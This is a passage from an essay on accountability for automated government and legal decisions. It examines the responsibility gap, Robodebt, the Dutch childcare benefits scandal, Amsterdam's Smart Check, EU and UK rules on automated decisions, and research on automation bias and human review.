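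Those responsible for the bombing were hard to identify because they had hidden their part in it. According to The Nation, investigators in 1973 could not establish that Henry Kissinger was the member of Nixon's staff who had presided over the cover-up. Computer records later helped expose the bombing. The Phnom Penh Post reports that people searching for missing servicemen found computer tapes showing the extent of the raids.

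Operation Igloo White, another part of the same war, fits Weizenbaum's argument better. *We Defend Every Place*, a chapter by the historian Paul Edwards, describes how the US Air Force scattered thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. When the sensors detected engine noise, body heat or the smell of urine, a computer in Thailand displayed a moving white "worm" on a map, calculated its course and directed jets to the spot. The computer could also release the bombs, and in most cases no American saw the target.

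The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. In 1971 a Senate subcommittee pointed out that the previous year's total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. Guerrillas had learned to set off the sensors with bags of urine and tape recordings of trucks. Daytime flights rarely found wrecks, and officials said the enemy had dragged them into the jungle overnight. Here people did trust a computerised system against strong evidence, but the evidence was easy to understand, so the program's complexity can't explain their trust.

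Automating a deception could, in one respect, make it harder to stop. In the Lavelle affair, a separate case from the same war, airmen falsified strike reports to conceal unauthorised bombing of North Vietnam. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the falsification came to light because a sergeant who had taken part wrote to his senator. If a program had altered the reports, fewer people would have been in a position to expose it.

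### The responsibility gap

Weizenbaum's patchworks at least consisted of lines that somebody had written. A program that learns from examples raises a further difficulty, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
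2. Some machines keep changing their behaviour as they learn, in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control.
3. Therefore neither the manufacturer nor the operator is responsible for some of the things these machines do.

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or face this gap, which traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

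The first premise is plausible. We don't blame a driver for a crash if her brakes failed without warning just after a proper service. The second premise is true of particular outputs. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide on Weizenbaum's book, makes the similar point that someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move.

Responsibility doesn't always require knowledge of the particular case, though. Suppose an agency tests a learning program and finds that it wrongly accuses 3% of the people it assesses. If the agency then runs it on 200,000 claimants, it should expect about 6,000 false accusations. It can't say in advance who they will be, but it has chosen to accept that many mistakes, and it can also choose what an accusation leads to. An agency that never tested the program has even less excuse, because it could have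 found out the error rate.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson made a related reply in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015). She argued that whether future machines create a responsibility gap will depend on how people choose to assign responsibility, and that complex technology doesn't make the gap inevitable. A legislature can require whoever deploys a program to answer for its results, just as many legal systems hold the owners of dangerous animals responsible even for an escape they didn't foresee.

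Matthias could answer that this settles who pays but not who deserves blame. That distinction is fair, and there may be rare harms for which careful people deserve no blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate blame from other forms of responsibility, including the duty of public officials to explain decisions to citizens. An official who could not have foreseen a mistake can still investigate it, explain it and stop it from happening again. A claimant wrongly told they owe a debt probably needs this more urgently than someone to blame.

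### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had already identified four barriers to accountability, through which the people responsible can avoid answering for what they do.

The first is "many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that no one person seems to have caused the harm. Nissenbaum discussed the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987 to six patients, some of whom died. Programming errors contributed, but so did poor testing, a slow response to the first reports and the manufacturer's decision to remove mechanical safeguards. Many people were therefore partly at fault.

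Her second barrier is the attitude that bugs are inevitable, which makes a programming error seem like nobody's fault. Weizenbaum had mentioned an error that destroyed 117 weather balloons at once on 11 September 1971. Even if every large program contains mistakes, someone may still have been responsible for catching this one.

The third barrier is the computer as scapegoat. A bank clerk who says "the computer made a mistake" ends the conversation, because the customer can't question the computer. The fourth is ownership without liability. Nissenbaum meant that software companies claimed all the rights of owners but disclaimed responsibility for the harm their products did.

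Nissenbaum proposed clearer standards of care for programmers and strict liability for some kinds of software. Under strict liability, a producer must pay for harm even without proof of fault. She also warned against treating accountability and liability as the same thing. For example, an insurer can compensate a patient burned by a machine even if no one has explained why it happened.

Her account differs from Matthias's because all four barriers can exist even when a program does exactly what its designers intended. Her account is therefore easier to apply to government agencies, whose most harmful systems have not always been complicated.

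### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. It compared the earnings people had reported to the department with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, while the tax figures typically covered a whole year. If the two totals differed and the person didn't explain why with evidence such as old payslips, the system spread the tax figure evenly across the fortnights it covered and recalculated the benefit.

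For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose her job, and draw benefits in the second half. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 that fortnight. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
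| Benefit she received | none | A$500 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit allowed on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$50 |

The system calculates that she received A$450 too much in each of the last 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850. She owes nothing, because she had no income when she claimed.

Averaging sometimes gives the right answer. If she had claimed benefits all year while earning A$200 a fortnight for half of it and A$800 for the other half, the average of A$500 would have produced the correct total, because the benefit falls by 50 cents per dollar earned throughout that range. The method fails when people stop claiming for part of the year, or when their earnings move in and out of the range in which the benefit falls steadily. Both are common among people with casual and seasonal jobs, who are also likely to need benefits.

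The Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Many had to look for payslips several years old to disprove a debt for which the department had no adequate evidence. A Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for money.

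Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led that commission. In her 2023 report, she called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging would not be lawful under existing legislation. The proposal that went to ministers the following year left out this advice. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the finding.

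Officials had further chances to stop. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged earnings alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other claimants were unlikely to learn of them. The government did not concede a test case until November 2019.

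### Why simple arithmetic did so much harm

Robodebt's central calculation was very simple, so Weizenbaum's account of patched programs can't explain what went wrong. Rosenberg's version explains a little more, because many claimants couldn't see how the department had arrived at their debts. The program was incomprehensible to them in relation to the question it was supposed to answer, which was how much benefit they should have received. Better letters would have helped them to object, but the department's lawyers had understood the problem before the scheme began.

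The computer's lack of understanding was not the main cause of the harm either. A program that could recognise casual work might have flagged its average as implausible, but the people who approved the scheme could recognise this too, and they went ahead. Adding understanding to a system therefore helps only if someone is prepared to act on it.

The officials' decisive failure was to use an average instead of investigating each person's earnings, and to continue after lawyers and a tribunal member had told them it was unlawful. Automation still made the harm much greater. If a clerk had needed an hour to raise each debt, the department could not have raised hundreds of thousands so cheaply, and some clerks would probably have objected. The expected savings depended on removing that work.

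Weizenbaum proposed a rule at a conference near Vienna in 1979 that fits the case better than his chapter does. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023), in *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason*, reports it as "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". An official who sent out debts based on an average, without other evidence, would have acted unlawfully even without a computer. Fuchs-Kittowski also reports that Weizenbaum liked to call himself a critic of society, not of AI.

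Robodebt showed Nissenbaum's problem of many hands. Lawyers, policy officials, technical staff and ministers in two departments each had a part in the scheme, and some later said they had relied on someone else to check its legality. Establishing who had known what took a Royal Commission with the power to demand documents. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Robodebt did not leave a responsibility gap of Matthias's kind, because the system did not learn and its results were predictable.

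Compensation came separately, through a class action. A 2020 settlement added A$112 million to the refunds the government had already promised. The claimants challenged that settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence of what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. Taxpayers fund these payments. Nissenbaum warned that paying for a harm is different from answering for it, and the class action achieved more compensation than accountability.

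### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare, and from 2013 it used a risk model to select claims for checking. The model learned from earlier correct and incorrect claims and scored new ones. Officials then examined the claims with the highest scores.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these officials were not told why the model had given a claim a high score. One factor in the score was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Staff had also used nationality, without the model, when looking for organised fraud.

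The harsh consequences made being selected more damaging. For example, a family's childcare might cost €12,000 a year, with the benefit covering €10,000. If the mother could prove that she had paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000, a proportionate rule might reclaim about €400. Under the tax authority's strict approach, she could lose the whole year's benefit and owe €10,000. If officials also decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they refused her an ordinary payment plan.

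Families lost their homes, and some parents lost their jobs or separated. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the following month, but his party won the March election and he stayed in office.

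Opacity explains more here than in Australia. An official who sees only a high score can't tell whether a missing document or the claimant's nationality produced it, and the claimant can't contest a reason that nobody knows. But somebody chose to give the model information about nationality. The designers and their managers could have foreseen that a program trained to find patterns might use that information, so they can't rely on Matthias's argument to excuse the result.

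The strict recovery rule did not depend on the model. If the tax authority had kept the model but reclaimed only the disputed share, far fewer families would have been ruined, although the selection would still have been discriminatory. Dropping the model but keeping the rule would still have left families whom officials selected by other means with crushing debts. Here people did the calculating, by applying an all-or-nothing formula to cases in which the size of the mistake, the parent's honesty and the effect on her children all called for judgement.

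The judges who heard the parents' appeals did much the same. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, accepted for years that the law required full repayment, and changed its interpretation only in October 2019. It later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long. These judges had lived human lives and could read each family's file, which is what Weizenbaum wanted from a judge, but that wasn't enough to make them question the rule.

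As in Australia, someone inside the agency had objected. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a 2017 memorandum that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. The computer could not have written that memorandum, so there is some value in having staff who can object, but an agency loses most of that value if their superiors are free to ignore them.

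### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam's welfare office tried to build a model, called Smart Check, that would avoid these faults. It was meant to flag welfare applications for closer review by an investigator, who would still decide what to do. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* made the story public in a joint investigation in June 2025.

The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 characteristics of an applicant, such as earlier benefit claims and assets, and calculated how much each one contributed to the score. The designers left out nationality, gender and age. They consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, and tested the model for bias before using it.

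Although the model did not use nationality, early tests showed that it wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. It had learned from past investigations, which people had chosen to open, and other facts in the files can indicate a person's background. The designers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more and others less, and the difference shrank.

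In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on real applications for three months. The bias reappeared in the other direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did but was no better at finding those that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project.

Amsterdam looked for evidence that its system was treating people unfairly, and those in charge stopped when they found it. In this important respect the project was a success compared with Robodebt, though it could also be counted as a failure, since the city spent years and several hundred thousand euros on a model it doesn't use. The model's transparency helped the city investigate, but the Australian government could have run a similar trial on its even simpler system by comparing a few hundred debts calculated from averaged income with the claimants'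 payslips.

Ending the project returned the work to caseworkers, whose earlier choices had supplied the model's training data. They may be no fairer than the model, and it's harder to run the same tests on them. Some members of the recipients' council had a more basic objection to treating people who apply for help as potential fraudsters, which no improvement in the error rates would have answered. Their objection raised Weizenbaum's question of whether such a system was good at all, while Amsterdam had mostly tried to make it work fairly.

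## Whether a human in the process preserves judgement

Like Amsterdam, many organisations that use software for serious decisions promise that a person will decide, using the software's output as advice. If this compromise works, the public gets the program's consistency, and claimants still deal with someone who has lived a human life and can answer for the result.

### What the reviewer has to add

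For the compromise to answer Weizenbaum, the reviewer must do more than sign off on the program's recommendation. Weizenbaum wanted wisdom and acceptable grounds, so her own view of the case must be able to change the result, and she needs reasons to give the claimant beyond the program's recommendation to refuse. He also feared that people would stop asking whether their goals were worth pursuing. A reviewer who can only accept or reject one flag at a time cannot ask that, so somebody else must be free to question the cut-off and what happens to people above it.

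How often an agency's reviewers disagree with the program doesn't show that they meet this standard. Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that reviewers reject | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations among those | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistakes in the final decisions | 10 | 90 | 50 |

Reviewers in offices A and B both agree with the program 96% of the time, but those in A correct most of its mistakes, while those in B add new ones. Office C would save money if it stopped using reviewers.

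### When a score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats decisions differently depending on whether a person takes part in them. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

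This seems to leave a loophole, because a bank could decide every loan application by score and have a clerk enter the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

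The Court held that calculating the score could itself be the decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan, which SCHUFA did automatically. The score also affected applicants significantly, since the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the Court reasoned, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

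Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks whose staff take part in the decision but follow the score almost every time, so an employee's approval would not make the score merely advisory. The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring, because the exceptions in Article 22 still apply. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this refusal and whether an exception covered it.

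Like the agreement rates in the table, the Court's test doesn't measure whether anybody exercised judgement. A bank whose staff examine every file thoroughly will still follow a very accurate score almost every time. The test measures how much the decision about an applicant depends on the score, and heavy dependence is a good reason to let her find out how the score works.

### What the applicant can find out

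The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with how much an applicant can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good.

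The Court held that she had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough. The Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever access would reveal a business secret.

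The made-up bail formula illustrates such an explanation, although a different EU law governs criminal cases. The defendant with two missed dates and a pending charge had a probability of about 0.48, so a court with a cut-off of 0.4 would detain him. The court could tell him that his probability would have been 0.31 with only one missed date, or 0.35 without the pending charge, and that it would have released him in either case. He could then check whether a clerk had recorded the second missed date by mistake. But the court would not have told him why a man with his record ought to be in jail, which is the kind of reason Afrouzi expects from a judge.

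The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for solely automated decisions, so an organisation may owe the claimant less information once a person takes a real part in the decision. This makes sense if that person can give reasons of their own, but otherwise the claimant may learn less than if the decision had been fully automated.

### *State v. Loomis*

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS risk scores even though their calculation remained secret. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. The trial judge mentioned his high scores before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score's accuracy without knowing how it was calculated.

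The court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider the scores but may not use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that they must give other reasons for the sentence. It also required any report that contains a score to carry written warnings, including that the company has not disclosed how it calculates the scores and that some studies have questioned how they classify minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

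This leaves the safeguard almost entirely to the sentencing judge. She has to give the score some weight, but not too much, without knowing how the company calculated it. She can't work out from a warning about minority offenders whether this man's score is too high, or by how much. Because she must also give other reasons for the sentence, an appeal court may be unable to tell from her explanation whether the score added a year to it.

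### Newer rules about the reviewer

The EU AI Act of 2024 is more specific about what a reviewer must be able to do. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

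These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products.

Article 22 may also change. The European Commission has proposed that the article should no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). Early in 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text in the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped this proposal. The Council agreed its position on the wider data protection package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*,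 2026). The European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*), so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

Britain has already loosened its version of the rule. The older UK rule, described in the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, allowed solely automated decisions with significant effects only under narrow conditions like those in the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, which EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* lists as 22A to 22D. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them object, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The act counts a decision as solely automated if it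 involves no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not exempt a decision from the safeguards.

Under the British change, a person may not look at a case until after an automated decision has been made, and then only if the claimant asks. This saves staff time on the many cases that nobody disputes. But like Robodebt, it relies on people to object, so those who don't understand a decision, or are too ill or frightened to challenge it, may never get a human review.

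California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. The act forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate its output using the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. The employer may not use output that the person can't corroborate.

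National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports an employee as chronically absent. If a reviewer finds from the employee's file that he was on protected leave, the employer can't use the report to fire him. The employer must also tell a dismissed worker that it relied primarily on the system and give him the contact details of a person who can provide more information.

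Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting that it imposed notice requirements on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The 2026 act doesn't cover hiring, promotion or independent contractors. Another new law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

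Requiring corroboration is better than requiring a signature, because it makes the reviewer look at something other than the program's output. But it doesn't require her to decide the case afresh. A manager who searches a ten-year personnel file for signs of poor attendance will probably find some, and may not look for years of good attendance. Employers may also argue that a score was not the primary factor, only one of several.

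### Automation bias

All these arrangements work only if a person who can overrule a program does so when it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flying task in which they had to watch gauges and respond to certain events. Some also had a computer aid that told them when to respond. The researchers explained that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

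When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time. Psychologists call the first kind of mistake an error of omission and the second an error of commission. Officials risk errors of omission if they stop checking claims that the computer hasn't flagged, and they make an error of commission if they pursue a flagged claimant even though her payslips contradict the flag.

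Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested doctors, who might be expected to be more careful than students with little at stake in a laboratory. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others.

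Training in using AI therefore didn't protect the doctors from bad advice. But every doctor in the experiment had access to recommendations, so the results can't show whether those who saw the planted errors did worse than they would have alone. That comparison matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, because real advice will be a mixture of good and bad.

### The Dane County trial

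Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, seem to have had the opposite tendency. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, researchers randomised which bail cases came with a Public Safety Assessment, an estimate of the defendant's risk based on facts such as age and criminal record. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a defendant without a deposit.

Using preliminary data from the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It found only suggestive evidence that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women regardless of their risk, and stricter towards men rated as risky.

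It is harder to tell whether the assessment improved the decisions, because of the same selective-labels problem as in New York. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the random assignment to overcome this problem. In an invented example, the judge sees the assessment in 1,000 cases and gives 700 people signature bonds, of whom 140 miss court or commit an offence. In another 1,000 cases, the judge does not see the assessment and again gives 700 people signature bonds, of whom 150 do so.

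Because cases were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number, R, of people who would misbehave on a signature bond. The judge put R − 140 of these people on cash bail with the assessment and R − 150 without it, so the assessment led the judge to put ten more of them on cash bail, whatever R is. By the same reasoning, it led the judge to put ten fewer harmless people on cash bail. The method assumes that the assessment affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

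In the real data, the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following its recommendations automatically would have produced worse ones. The judge apparently had good reason not to follow the recommendations more closely, which should please someone who wants judges to think for themselves. But a county that adopted the assessment to reduce mistakes would be disappointed.

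The trial may not predict what would happen if every case came with a score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the trial's data to simulate how the design of such an experiment can affect the result. For instance, a judge's response to one score may depend on how many she has already seen. A judge who gets a score in half of her cases regularly practises deciding without one.

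*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, likewise concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges are used to making up their own minds and rarely have to justify disagreeing with software. Benefits officials with a daily target probably find it harder to disagree, so the findings about judges may not apply to them.

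### People and AI compared with either alone

Supporters of the compromise often expect a person and a program together to do better than either alone, because each will catch the other's mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this idea by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together.

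The table gives average differences as Hedges' g, which is calculated much like the effect size d in the Therabot trial. A negative number means the combination did worse.

| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |

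People usually did better with AI than without it, so if the law requires a person to decide, giving her a good program is likely to help. But when the program was better than the people, letting them make the final decision produced worse results than using the program alone. One likely reason is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when the program is wrong. People and AI together also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions. Results varied a lot around these averages, and most of the experiments took place before chatbots were in common use.

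A later trial with doctors fits this pattern. Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases that asked how to manage a patient's care, a task with fewer clear right answers than diagnosis. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources and took about two minutes longer per case, but they did no better than GPT-4 alone. Experts marked the answers, so the scores measure the quality of the doctors' written reasoning rather than patient outcomes.

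These results are a problem for anyone who defends human review on the grounds that it improves accuracy. If programs keep improving, reviewers will make the average decision worse on more tasks. A legislature could still require a person to decide, just as it might let citizens defend themselves in court although lawyers would usually do it better. But it would then be relying on Weizenbaum's objection, or on the value of being judged by an equal, and it should be open about the extra mistakes the requirement would cause.

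### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the public policy scholar Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, and that the policies also cause harm. An agency can adopt an unreliable program it might otherwise have had to abandon by promising that an official will check the results, and the public worries less because somebody appears to be in control.

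Promising human review can also shift blame to the reviewer. If an official approves a bad recommendation, her superiors can say she should have caught it, although they chose the program and gave her a minute to review each file. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Nissenbaum complains of the reverse, that people use the computer as a scapegoat. A claimant may encounter both problems in the same agency.

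Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before using one. The public would then have a chance to review the plan. He thinks checking individual cases cannot fix an algorithm that is inaccurate, unfair or too narrow for the problem. The Dutch childcare scandal supports this, because an official who reviewed each flag perfectly could still have ruined families under the strict recovery rule.

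Green's argument is strongest against rules that require a human reviewer but don't address whether the reviewer makes any difference. Simply dropping these rules would be a mistake, because an agency that no longer needs a reviewer may use the same flawed program without one. Green's general claim that people can't oversee algorithms is also too pessimistic, since people in some offices have done so.

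### When reviewers catch mistakes

One such office takes reports of possible child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its staff decide which reports to investigate, with the help of software that produces a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to sometimes display the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with those the software should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

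The staff didn't know about the fault, so they must have been responding to other information. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, whereas the Dutch officials saw a high score without the reasons for it. In a later study of the same office, Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The staff's decisions reduced it to 9. Neither study shows that every override was right, and a smaller gap doesn't establish that the right children got help.

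The order in which a reviewer receives information can also matter. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people followed fewer of a program's wrong suggestions when the design made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the program's. Participants liked these designs less than ones that were easier to use. An agency that chooses software by asking its staff what they prefer may therefore choose a design that leads them to follow more wrong suggestions.

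Reviewers need time to use the information they have. An official who approves 200 recommendations in a four-hour morning spends an average of 72 seconds on each. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the same files would take 50 hours, which may cost more than the program saves. An agency could limit full reviews to refusals, or to cases where a mistake would do the most damage. It should then check a random sample of the rest, or it will not learn about errors of omission.

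An official needs more than an override button to have the authority to refuse a recommendation. She will accept more recommendations if rejecting one means extra paperwork, or if her manager treats a mistaken override as her fault and a mistaken approval as the computer's. But accountability can also work in the claimant's favour. In a further experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

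An agency can test whether its reviewers have what they need. It could mix 100 files with known errors into their normal work, without telling them which ones, and count how many they catch. If they catch 20, the safeguard mostly doesn't work, and the agency can change the workload or the information on the screen and test again. The test is cheap and produces the kind of evidence Green asks for, but it can only include errors the agency already recognises, so it won't reveal a rule that is unjust to everyone.

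Skilled reviewers may lose some of their skill once they start working with a program. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI that points out possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the fall. A court that uses a program to draft judgments could guard against a similar loss by having its judges decide some cases without a draft. Comparing those cases with the rest would also show how much the drafts affect the results.
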